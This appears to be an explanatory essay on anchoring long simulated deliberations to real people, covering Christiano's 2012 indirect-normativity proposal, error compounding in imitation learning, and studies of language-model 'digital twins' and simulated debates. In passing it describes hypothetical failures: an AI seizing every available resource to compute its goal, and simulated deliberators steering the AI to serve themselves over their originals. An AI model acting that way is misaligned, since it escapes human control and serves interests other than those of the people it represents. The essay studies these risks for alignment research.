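# Designs for keeping long simulated deliberations anchored to real humans

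## What is a simulated deliberation, and what would anchor it to real people?

The people who build a powerful AI system have to give it a goal. They can try to write the goal down directly, as a list of rules or a formula that scores outcomes, or they can name a procedure and have the system pursue whatever that procedure would recommend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the second approach "indirect normativity". *Indirect normativity*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of appealing to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

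Idealized reflection is the thinking that a person or group would do with far more time, information and care than they have. Nobody can carry it out, so a computer would have to approximate it using models of those people. This approximation is called a simulated deliberation, and each model is a simulated deliberator. No model matches its original exactly, and the thinking might run for centuries of subjective time, with each stretch starting from the results of the last. Small mismatches could add up until the conclusion is no longer one that the real people would have reached. Several designs try to prevent this by tying the simulated thinking back to living people.

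### Why define an aim by reflection at all

*Indirect decision theory*, a short essay on AI goals, explains the motive using a utility function, which assigns every possible world a number for how good it is. Its author thinks some such function probably describes their own preferences, but doubts that it has a simple specification and is certain they don't know it. So the essay defines the utility U(w) of a world w as how good the author would judge w to be after an ideal process of reflection. A powerful AI should then choose the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w), given that it does a.

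The definition also leaves room for moral learning, unlike a list of today's values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post largely hostile to the approach, agrees that an AI should not learn a fixed set of human values, because people revise theirs in light of new evidence and ideas. But its author argues that the problem is no easier, because philosophers who disagree about what is right also disagree about how to find out.

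An AI with an aim of this kind could act before the reflection was over. *Superintelligence 21*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares it to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. The helper acts on a best guess while trying to find out more.

### Christiano's 2012 proposal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea a mathematical form as a definition of utility.

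1. Take high-resolution data about one real human brain, and define H as the simplest mathematical system that matches the data. Nobody has to find H. A brute-force search over possible models would pick it out in principle, and for a definition that is enough.
2. Connect H to T, a hypothetical environment that contains a computer without limits on time or memory. The formal definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would do for the computer, or a specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. The person modelled by H can use it to run copies of themselves, simulate other people and think for as long as they like.
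3. Let the process end in a single number. The simulated people need not write out a theory of value. They can simulate the AI, watch how it reasons about them, and set the number high or low accordingly, for instance to induce the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent.
4. Build an AI whose goal is to make that number large. The AI does not have to run the process. It reasons about what the output would be.

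*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which mathematicians can define in one line and estimate well but cannot compute exactly.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. In Christiano's example, an AI that does not know the exact form of U, but can follow any reasoning that humans can, works out that people would probably condemn torture on reflection, and so avoids it. As a counterexample, one early reader proposed replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and starting the definition of H with a brute-force search that undoes the hash. U is mathematically the same as before. People can still guess that it counts torture as bad, because they know where the data came from, but an AI that has only the formal definition cannot. Christiano's essay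 had already suggested that an AI unable to follow the human reasoning could borrow people's models of one another, or simply ask people. The same reader doubted this too, because the AI would already need a usable model of a human to borrow such models, and getting one from raw brain data may take more computing power than it starts with. Another worry was that an AI that found no shortcut would seize every resource it could to run the computation.

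Christiano called the proposal an inadequate solution to the problem of controlling AI and did not recommend building it. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. The precision matters because it lets critics say concretely what is wrong with the proposal.

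### The deliberator's situation

Much of the early criticism was about what would happen to the person inside the simulation. One reader compared it to being kidnapped and shut in a box for the rest of your life to settle an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years you might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. A faithful simulation of your brain would do the same, and nobody knows how to remove the resentment and boredom without damaging the rest. Christiano replied that the comparison ignores the computer the person would have. Among the first things they would do with it are build a very pleasant place to work and create a community, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of others, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

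Creating companions addresses the loneliness but puts a heavy load on the first person. Another critic pointed out that this person must create the companions, organize them into a society that stays productive and keeps its values, and meanwhile prevent their own values from shifting. The critic thought this far too hard for one person, and that seems right. Another objection was that a small difference at the start might produce a very different conclusion, because early choices about the environment shape whoever makes the later ones. Someone with total control over their surroundings would also be strongly tempted to slide into artificial pleasure or to put the question off forever.

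Christiano himself raised the further problem that anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer in the room would realize they were hypothetical. He expected this discovery to change his own views on how much hypothetical people matter. A reader raised the related objection that if human values turn out to have a large selfish part, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of their originals.

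These objections do not depend on errors in the brain model. Even a perfect copy of a person can reach conclusions the person would not have reached, because its circumstances are so strange. Christiano later gave this as one of two concerns behind a new version of the proposal, which relies on a chain of delegates living in the real world. He wrote that hypothetical humans very unlike existing ones might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions different from ours. He was more concerned that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

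Choices about how to model the deliberator also cause problems. A hungry person is less charitable and thinks less clearly, so a designer might leave hunger out. But *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that the capacity to go hungry may be part of what grounds human sympathy. If so, leaving it out settles an ethical question by engineering. The paper raises the same objection to choosing how long to run the simulation. It grants that the deliberator's moral views might stabilize in the long run, but whether they would is unknown. These arguments rest on imagined cases, which show that the outcome could be sensitive to such choices but not how sensitive.

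### What would count as a good approximation

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, thought the approach was worth exploring but saw a gap in it. Predicting a very long deliberation exactly may be computationally infeasible, so someone would have to specify what counts as a valid approximate prediction. That is hard to do without already having specified the goal in some other way.

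It can be hard to tell which of two wrong predictions of a moral conclusion is closer to being right. One might be right about the treatment of animals and wrong about the treatment of future generations, while the other is the reverse. Which is closer depends on how much each subject matters, and the deliberation was supposed to find that out. Ordinary quantities don't have this problem. For example, an estimate of π that is off in the fifth decimal place is better than one that is off in the second.

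Christiano agreed that exact prediction was out of reach. He proposed defining the utility function U as whatever the deliberation would output, and building a system that maximizes U given its uncertainty about U. The approximation is then a spread of probabilities, which can be judged by the usual standards for reasoning under uncertainty, so no separate measure of closeness is needed. But the probabilities must be sensible on a question whose answer nobody will ever see, and Christiano was not optimistic about this. He accepted that no known technique could implement a utility function defined so abstractly, and he regarded the approach as "at best plan B", to fall back on if nothing with more direct feedback works.

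The biggest difference between a long deliberation and a short one is feedback. If an AI predicts what someone will say tomorrow, anyone can check the prediction the next day. Another participant in the discussion with Kosoy said that a somewhat wrong model of human behaviour is tolerable for short-term predictions because they can be checked against what happens, but that nothing reveals when a procedure for extracting a person's values has gone wrong. Anchoring can restore some of the missing feedback if designers can break a long deliberation into pieces that living people are able to check.

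### Drift, and changes of mind that are not drift

A simulated deliberation runs in steps. Each step is a bounded stretch of simulated thinking that starts from the result of the previous step. The real person and the simulated deliberator both start from the person's present view, r(0). After n steps of reflection, the person would have reached position r(n), and the simulated deliberator has reached s(n). The distance between r(0) and r(n) is the person's change of mind. Drift is the movement of s(n) away from r(n).

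Suppose a woman now thinks that people born in a thousand years matter less than people alive today, but would come to count them equally if she had a century to think about it. A simulated deliberator that comes to count them equally has not drifted, even though its view has changed a great deal. One that still holds her original opinion after a simulated century has drifted, because she would have changed her mind by then. Neither a stable view nor a surprising conclusion is therefore enough to show whether a simulation is accurate.

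Christiano remarked in the discussion with Kosoy that people may have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, which would develop differently depending on the path their reflection takes. If so, r(n) is the range of positions the real person might have reached, depending on what they happened to read or discuss first, and drift means leaving that range. Whether r(n) is a range or a single position, nobody can observe it, so telling drift from learning takes indirect evidence.

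### Three kinds of stand-in

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier post from the same reading group, describes brain emulation as replicating a human brain in great detail. Nobody has done it for a human. One worry is that a slightly botched copy would be useless. Christiano replied that the fragility of minds helps, because a wrong model soon makes bad predictions and observers can rule it out quickly. That is a fair point about faults that show up in observed behaviour, but observers would miss a slight bias that takes fifty subjective years to matter.

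A language model learns to produce text from very large collections of human writing. A developer can make it stand in for a particular person by prompting it with a description of them or an interview with them, or by training it further on their words. The model imitates what the person says but may not share the processes that made them say it. Unlike human brain emulations, these stand-ins already exist, so researchers can compare them with the people they represent.

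An AI can also predict a person's judgement without simulating any deliberation. *Superintelligence 21* quotes Christiano's description of an "approval-directed" agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a human named Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating, without Hugh's lengthy consideration ever taking place. The 2012 proposal is a hybrid, because its definition includes a brain model but the working AI only makes predictions about that model. Real people can question an emulation or a language model partway through a deliberation and read its reasons, but a prediction of the final judgement gives them much less to examine. Christiano has said that in his later version, the AI would reason about future people very abstractly and couldn't predict any of their statements in detail.

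### Five controls and four costs

Designers have five main ways to limit drift. Checkpoints are scheduled points at which real people examine, correct or replace the state of a simulated deliberation. Short horizons limit how long one simulated deliberator thinks before it stops or hands its unfinished work to another. An ensemble gives many simulated deliberators the same question and combines their answers, in the hope that their individual errors cancel. Verification tests an intermediate conclusion before the next step builds on it. With uncertainty tracking, the simulation estimates how reliable its deliberators are on the question at hand and calls in a real person when the estimate falls too low.

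Every design has drawbacks. It can take up real people's hours, the time living people spend answering, reading and correcting. It can require computation, both for the deliberators and for any checks on them. It can add delay, the calendar time between posing a question and having a usable conclusion. It can also give up depth of reflection, leaving out part of idealized reflection by stopping early or by discarding conclusions that living people cannot yet follow. If real people pull a deliberation back to their present opinions at every turn, they keep it from drifting but also from discovering anything.

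Reducing one of these burdens can increase another or allow more drift. If a real person spends one hour reviewing each simulated week of a century-long deliberation, the reviews take 5,200 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. A one-hour review of each simulated year takes only 100 hours in total, but the deliberator could then go wrong for up to a year before the next review.

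## How fast do errors grow as a simulated deliberation gets longer?

How far a deliberator can go wrong in an unreviewed year depends on whether its mistakes fade as the thinking continues, stay the same size, or lead to further mistakes. A very simple model separates these possibilities, and research on machines that copy human behaviour gives some idea of which to expect.

### A model with two numbers

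Let e(n) be the drift after n steps, the distance between the simulated s(n) and the real people's r(n). Suppose that

e(n+1) = a × e(n) + b.

Each step introduces a new departure from the real people's thinking, the per-step error b. It also multiplies the existing error by the carry-over factor a, so old errors fade if a is below 1 and grow if a is above 1.

In an invented example, a panel of simulated people deliberates for 100 simulated years, in one-year steps, on how much weight animals' interests deserve. A drift of 0 means the panel holds the view the real people would have reached, and 1 means its view has no remaining connection to those people. The panel starts at 0, and b is 0.01. Nobody has measured drift or b for a deliberation of this kind.

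If a = 0.9, the panel loses a tenth of its accumulated error each year, perhaps because it keeps going back to the evidence on whether fish feel pain and each time corrects part of an earlier misreading. Drift then rises towards b/(1 − a) = 0.1 and levels off. It reaches 0.09 by year 22, and another thousand years would add only about 0.01.

If a = 1, errors keep their original size, so the total drift depends on their direction. A panel that becomes slightly too dismissive of animals every year drifts by 100 × 0.01 = 1 over 100 years. If each year's error is equally likely to go either way, most of the errors cancel, and the typical drift after n years is √n × 0.01, or 0.1 after 100 years.

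If a = 1.05, each year of thinking increases the existing error by 5%, and drift passes 1 in year 37. For example, a panel that has wrongly dismissed fish might stop reading about them, and then see less reason to read about insects.

| Case | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| a = 1, errors in one direction | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| a = 1, errors in random directions | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
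| a = 1.05 | 0.13 | past 1 | past 1 |

More accurate simulated people would help much less when a is 1.05 than in the other cases. Halving b halves the final drift when a is 0.9 or 1, but when a is 1.05 it only delays the loss of all connection from year 37 to year 50. Cutting b to a tenth delays it only to year 81. Errors also have to fade fairly quickly for the fading to help much. With a = 0.99 and the original b, drift still reaches 0.63 by year 100.

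These cases would be hard to tell apart in a short trial. After ten years, a panel with a = 1.05 has drifted by 0.13 and one with a = 1 by 0.10, a difference that would be easy to miss in practice.

The carry-over factor depends on how people reflect and on how good the simulation is. If thoughtful people tend to reach similar views wherever they start, a slightly mistaken deliberator will return to those views too. If early choices shape later ones, as some early critics of Christiano's 2012 proposal feared, even a very good copy will move steadily away from the person it copies. Using a single constant a is also a simplification, because the factor could be below 1 for factual mistakes, which evidence can correct, and above 1 for changes in what the panel cares about, since the panel will judge the next change by its altered values.

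### Why a copy's mistakes can lead to more mistakes

The best-developed theory of this kind of error comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, engineers record the expert, such as a driver, and train the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any situation.

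*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that imitating an expert is riskier than ordinary prediction because the program's actions affect which situations it meets next. A copy that steers slightly too far to the right gets a view of the road's edge that the expert never recorded, and is then more likely to steer badly again. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the copy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the excess would be about Tε.

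A short calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows why the loss grows with the square of the run's length. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the copy never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most about T²ε. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, the copy loses half a step on average over a run of 100 steps and two steps over a run of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the loss.

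This calculation assumes that the copy never recovers from a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) allows for recovery. It defines u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and shows that the excess cost is at most uTε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows only in proportion to length. But ε must now be the copy's error rate in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, so the expert usually has to supply corrections in those situations.

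Their u is closely related to the carry-over factor. If the effect of a mistake is multiplied by a at every step, an error of size 1 adds 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a) in total. At a = 0.9 the total is 10, however long the run. Ross and colleagues give an estimate of u with the same form for tasks in which the effects of the past fade at a steady rate.

The square in T²ε overstates the problem for a deliberation, because only the conclusion matters, whereas a driving program is penalized for every second it spends off the road. Under the same pessimistic assumption that one mistake is fatal, the probability of being lost at the final step is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is at most Tε. Similarly, in the running example with a = 1 and errors in one direction, the final drift grows in proportion to the number of years, while the sum of the drift over all the years grows with the square. Linear growth is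 still enough to ruin a long deliberation. With a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each of 100 steps, the chance of ending up lost is 63%.

### Can better training remove the penalty for length?

Ross and Bagnell's result left open whether another method could do better. In their example, a copy with error rate ε suffers the quadratic loss, but Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration.

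Rajaraman and colleagues then proved a more general limit. Every learning method has some task on which its expected loss is at least of order |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the learner can practise and query the expert as it goes, because some situations will not have come up during practice. In those situations, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where any action would lead.

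The proof is about the worst possible task, and it treats situations as entries in a table, so knowing what to do in one gives no information about the others. It also assumes that the learner does not know in advance how actions change the situation. When the learner does know this, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, Rajaraman and colleagues could reduce the loss to order |S|T^1.5/N or better.

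Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra argued in 2024 that the penalty for length can disappear entirely if the model is trained with the logarithmic loss. This loss, the usual choice for language models, penalizes a model for giving low probability to what the expert actually did. Adding it up over the steps is equivalent to fitting the probability of the whole sequence at once. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, a 2025 follow-up by Rohatgi, Block, Foster and colleagues, restates the result for language models.

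Let Π be the set of candidate models and n the number of complete demonstrations. Hellinger distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. With 95% confidence, the squared Hellinger distance between the copy's distribution over sequences and the expert's is at most 2 log(20|Π|)/n. If each whole sequence gets a score between 0 and 1, the copy's average score is at most the Hellinger distance (not squared) below the expert's. The number of steps, T, does not appear in the bound, so the bound is the same for 100 steps as for 10,000.

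This holds only if one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, the demonstrations are full length, and the set of candidates doesn't grow much with T. Using the same parameters at every step meets the last condition. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound is compatible with this because they score every step separately, so the total loss can reach T. They also let the expert follow a different rule at each step, so the learner has more to learn in a longer task.

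The exact match is the hardest condition to accept for simulated people, and Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens without it. They constructed a case in which some candidate comes close to the expert, but training with the logarithmic loss picks one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor of order T. A known statistical method can use the demonstrations to avoid this amplification, but it requires too much computation to be practical. Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can lead to amplification of at least order T. Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that, for a simplified class of language models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better.

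Some experimental evidence supports blaming the mismatch. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts to control simulated walking bodies using the body's full state, then trained copies that saw only the three most recent observations. They varied the runs from 50 to 450 steps and adjusted the results for length and for the copies' average prediction error. The copies' shortfall still grew strongly with length under behaviour cloning, and less strongly when the expert corrected them during training. Foster and co-authors had found little dependence on length in similar tasks where the copy could represent the expert. Song and colleagues concluded that mismatch may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data. However, this compares two separate sets of experiments, so other differences could have contributed.

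A language model that imitates a person is in much the same position as those copies, because it has the person's words but not the memories and feelings behind them. Song and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests that this missing information need not always make errors build up. They considered a copy that receives a misleading observation with a small probability δ at each step. If the hidden state changes predictably, later observations clear up the confusion, and an ideal copy's total error stays of order δ however long the run. If the hidden state changes unpredictably, the error can grow to order δT over T steps. In a deliberation, the first case would be a simulated person whose misunderstood motives become clear as the discussion goes on, and the second would be one whose mood and attention keep changing in ways the model cannot observe.

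### When errors multiply

In the results so far, errors grow no faster than a power of T, and sometimes do not grow with T at all. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found exponential growth, as in the a = 1.05 case, for actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. The result is surprising because the environment and the expert both damp disturbances, so the effect of a small push quickly dies away, yet the copy can still amplify its own errors.

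Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own environment steady but would destabilize the other. The learner can't determine from the recordings which environment it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. If the learner imitates well, its corrections make its errors larger in one of the environments. In a simulation of such a system, random actions, or none at all, caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy the researchers tried.

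The theorem covers copies that respond smoothly to their current situation, with at most a simple kind of randomness. Expert recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem if the expert's own behaviour keeps the system stable. More complex policies can also help, such as those that choose several actions at a time (action chunking). *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which the error of a step-by-step copy grows as 2^T over T steps. Choosing k actions at a time can reduce this to order (k + 1)^(T/k), provided the copy predicts the whole chunk well. For 100 steps in chunks of ten, the growth factor falls from about 10^30 to about 2.6 × 10^10, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. A copy that acts on out-of-date observations gets the same benefit, which suggests that errors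 grow partly because the copy reacts to situations that its own recent errors have distorted.

Language models choose words from a fixed list, so this theorem does not apply to them directly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes error compounding as less severe when situations and actions are discrete. A brain emulation would involve continuous quantities, but the theorem does not cover it either, because its makers would be copying the brain's structure as well as its behaviour. The theorem does show that a simulated deliberation is not guaranteed to be self-correcting just because human deliberation is.

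### Evidence from language models on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models' errors compound on a task with no difficult steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. The best model in this test, which answered without first reasoning in writing, was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below even odds within 15.

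Sinha and colleagues then altered the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was on later turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The two-number model shows the same effect when the factor a is above 1, because the error added in a step, b + (a − 1) × e(n), then increases with the error already present. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a simpler task in which the model kept a written counter. Inserting blocks of text into the record damaged the counter far more than the work within each step. A long deliberation depends heavily on this carried-over record, because every year starts from the conclusions of the last.

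Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that errors leveled off. They had small language models play customers in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline, and measured how far the models' word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model. They fitted nearly the same equation as above, relating the change in divergence on each turn to its current size. Divergence settled at a steady level, as it does when a is below 1. Reminding the models of the customer's goal lowered the estimated level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for one model.

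This is weak evidence about a century of reflection. The conversations lasted about ten turns, and the standard of comparison was another language model. Measurement noise also makes errors look more self-correcting than they are, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The customers also had a fixed goal to return to, while a panel on the moral weight of animals is supposed to work out what its goal should be.

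### What carries over to a century of reflection

The mechanism Ross and Bagnell described applies readily to deliberation. A mistaken conclusion in year 5 changes which questions the panel asks in year 6, and may lead it to consider arguments from a position that no real person has held. The developers then have no examples of how a real person would reason from there. Ross and Bagnell's numerical guarantees are much harder to apply to deliberation.

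Imitation learning measures success by a score called the reward, but deliberation has no such score. This is a bigger problem for experiments than for theory. Foster and his co-authors' bound holds for every possible score between 0 and 1, including one that nobody knows how to calculate. Song and colleagues, however, could detect a shortfall only because they could score how well the bodies walked.

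The theory also averages over many runs of the expert from the same starting conditions, but the real people cannot go back and reflect for another century. A computer can rerun a simulated panel many times. Reruns would expose random errors, which differ from run to run, but not errors that every run shares. If every run is too dismissive of animals by the same amount each year, all of them will reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like evidence that the answer is right.

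The most serious gap is that no one has recorded a person reflecting for a century. Both n in Foster and his co-authors' bound and N in Rajaraman and colleagues' bounds are the number of complete demonstrations, which here is zero. Developers can record people thinking for hours or days, but must then assume that a copy that matches them over those periods will still match them in year 60. One assumption of Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, that the effects of actions are unknown, doesn't hold for a deliberation conducted purely in text, because each action adds words to the transcript. But their more favourable guarantee still depends on the number of possible situations, and almost every long transcript is a new situation.

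Designers could still learn something about the carry-over factor without knowing r(n). They could start two runs of the same panel from slightly different views about animals, give both the same reading, and see whether the gap between them closes or widens. If it widens, small errors will probably grow too, and making the simulated people more accurate will only delay large errors. A closing gap is less informative, because both runs could be converging on a conclusion the real people would reject.

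## How closely do today's simulated people track real ones?

Running a simulated panel from two different starting views tests how its errors carry over, but not whether the panel resembles the people it represents. Researchers check resemblance by asking a language model and the person it simulates the same questions. Most of the evidence concerns single answers to survey questions. A few studies look at group discussion, and the research on long conversations mostly uses practical tasks that don't involve values.

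### One person's answers

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an early test. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer as that person. The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes and behaviour, twice, two weeks apart. The simulations matched the participants' answers 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The study's headline accuracy of 85% is the first number divided by the second.

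The division is reasonable, since a simulation can hardly be expected to match someone's answers more often than that person repeats them. The simulations still missed almost a third of the answers, so the 85% should not be read as the share they got right. On the same scale, random guessing would reach about 33%, and a simulation given only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

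Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, giving it each participant's answers to other surveys as well as the interview. These simulations matched the participants' answers on 73% of questions, while the participants matched their own earlier answers on 80% when asked again two weeks later. The researchers also checked whether each simulation was closer to its person or to the model's default answers, which it gave when it had no information about anyone. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the default answers on 75% of questions and with the real person on 61%. Simulations given the interview and surveys agreed with the default answers on 64% and with the real person on 73%.

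The extra information did not help with economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much real money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations differed from the participants' choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices varied by 0.21 between sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when something is at stake. A simulated deliberation built from interviews could have the same limitation.

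A model may also do well on a famous survey because its training text described the results. Later studies of digital twins, which are language models each given data about one real person, reduced this problem by using new questions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the data behind these twins. A representative US sample of 2,058 people answered 500 questions over four sessions, taking 2.4 hours on average. In a first test on held-back questions, the twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the participants' consistency with their own earlier answers.

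For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and the researchers registered all of them in advance. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's, relative to the scale's range. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

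| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins with 500 answers did not differ significantly in accuracy from those with 14 demographic facts. The twins with 500 answers were better at telling people apart, but their correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. These figures come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

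Park and colleagues' 2024 study reported much higher correlations, partly because it calculated them across questions for each person. A model can score well that way just by giving common answers. The kind of question probably matters too. The twins showed the expected effect strongly in a well-known experiment on whether people stick with a preselected option, but not in a newly designed one. A panel that deliberates for decades would spend most of its time on unfamiliar questions, so the mega-study is the better guide, though it used an older model than Park and colleagues' latest work.

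### Errors that a whole group shares

In the mega-study, averaging the twins' answers often did not cancel out their individual errors. Across outcomes, the twins' mean answer differed from the real participants' mean by an average of 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of all the twins was about as accurate as the average of ten real people. Designers would therefore gain little by adding more twins of the same kind.

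Many of the errors had a recognizable direction. The twins were more trusting than their human counterparts, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. They also knew more and reasoned more carefully. Some of this difference in knowledge and reasoning might not be drift, because the real people would presumably also become better informed over a century of reflection. But we can't assume that they would also become more accepting of hiring by algorithm.

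The twins' answers also varied less than the real participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' latest simulations, the spread of answers was 70% of the real spread when the simulations used demographic facts and 87% when they used interviews and surveys. Even with interviews and surveys, the simulated people's attitudes followed their political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38 instead of the real 0.26. A simulated panel on the moral weight of animals would probably contain too few people with unusual combinations of views, such as a conservative rancher who worries about fish welfare, and so might miss arguments that would change the other members' minds.

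Other results for groups look better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups on opinion surveys 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. About 6% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. On questions held back from training, though, its error was only 19% smaller than that of assuming every group answers like the country as a whole.

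Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, got far worse results for South Korea. They put eight policy questions from national surveys to 640 simulated Koreans, each with a written profile. With the model GPT-6-sol, the simulated share of a group choosing a given position differed from the real share by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times. None of the six models tested got the direction right in most comparisons.

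The two studies probably disagree because their models had different amounts of survey data. The European system was trained on surveys from the same families as those in the main test, and the Claude models it was compared with did about as well after seeing a few examples. The Korean personas had a life story but no survey results. If that explains the difference, accurate group predictions depend on having real answers to closely related questions, which no survey can supply for the questions a panel reaches in year 60.

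### When simulated people talk to each other

Single answers show how far a simulated person is from the real one at the start. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence of what happens once simulated people begin to reason together. The researchers had a language model play 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, each with a different background story, in debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debater was told only that it was an American, so its answers showed the model's own leanings. After each round, the researchers asked every debater to rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10.

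The partisans moved towards the third debater. On three of the four topics, the model leaned towards the Democratic position, and the Republicans gave up much of their own. They moved the same way without the third debater. Two simulated Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate, whereas a study of real Labour and Conservative supporters in England found that like-minded groups became more polarized. Most of the movement came in the first round, with little after the ninth reply.

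Taubenfeld and colleagues then kept the background stories the same but trained the model on 2,000 answers it had produced while playing a Republican. The debaters' views shifted towards the Republican side, which is good evidence that the model's leanings caused the movement. The models are now old, but Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with six newer ones.

In terms of the two-number model, a pull like this makes the carry-over factor a less than 1, which would normally be good news. Suppose the real person's view stays at r, the language model's own leaning is m, and at each step the simulated person keeps a fraction a of the distance to m. Then

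s(n+1) = a × s(n) + (1 − a) × m.

Subtracting r from both sides gives

e(n+1) = a × e(n) + (1 − a) × (m − r).

This is the earlier equation with b = (1 − a) × (m − r), so drift levels off at b/(1 − a) = m − r. By then the simulated person holds the model's opinion, because errors fade relative to that opinion rather than the real person's. If the model's view of animals is 0.4 away from the real panel's and the simulated panel closes a tenth of its remaining gap with the model each year, drift reaches 0.26 after ten years and almost 0.40 after fifty.

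Jang and colleagues came close to running the test with two starting points on their Korean personas. They had groups of six personas discuss questions for three rounds, starting with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended close together, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody had held at the start. On five of the seven, the real population's current view lay outside the range of those endpoints, so runs that converged could still misrepresent present opinion. Real Koreans might also have changed their views after a discussion, so this does not prove drift.

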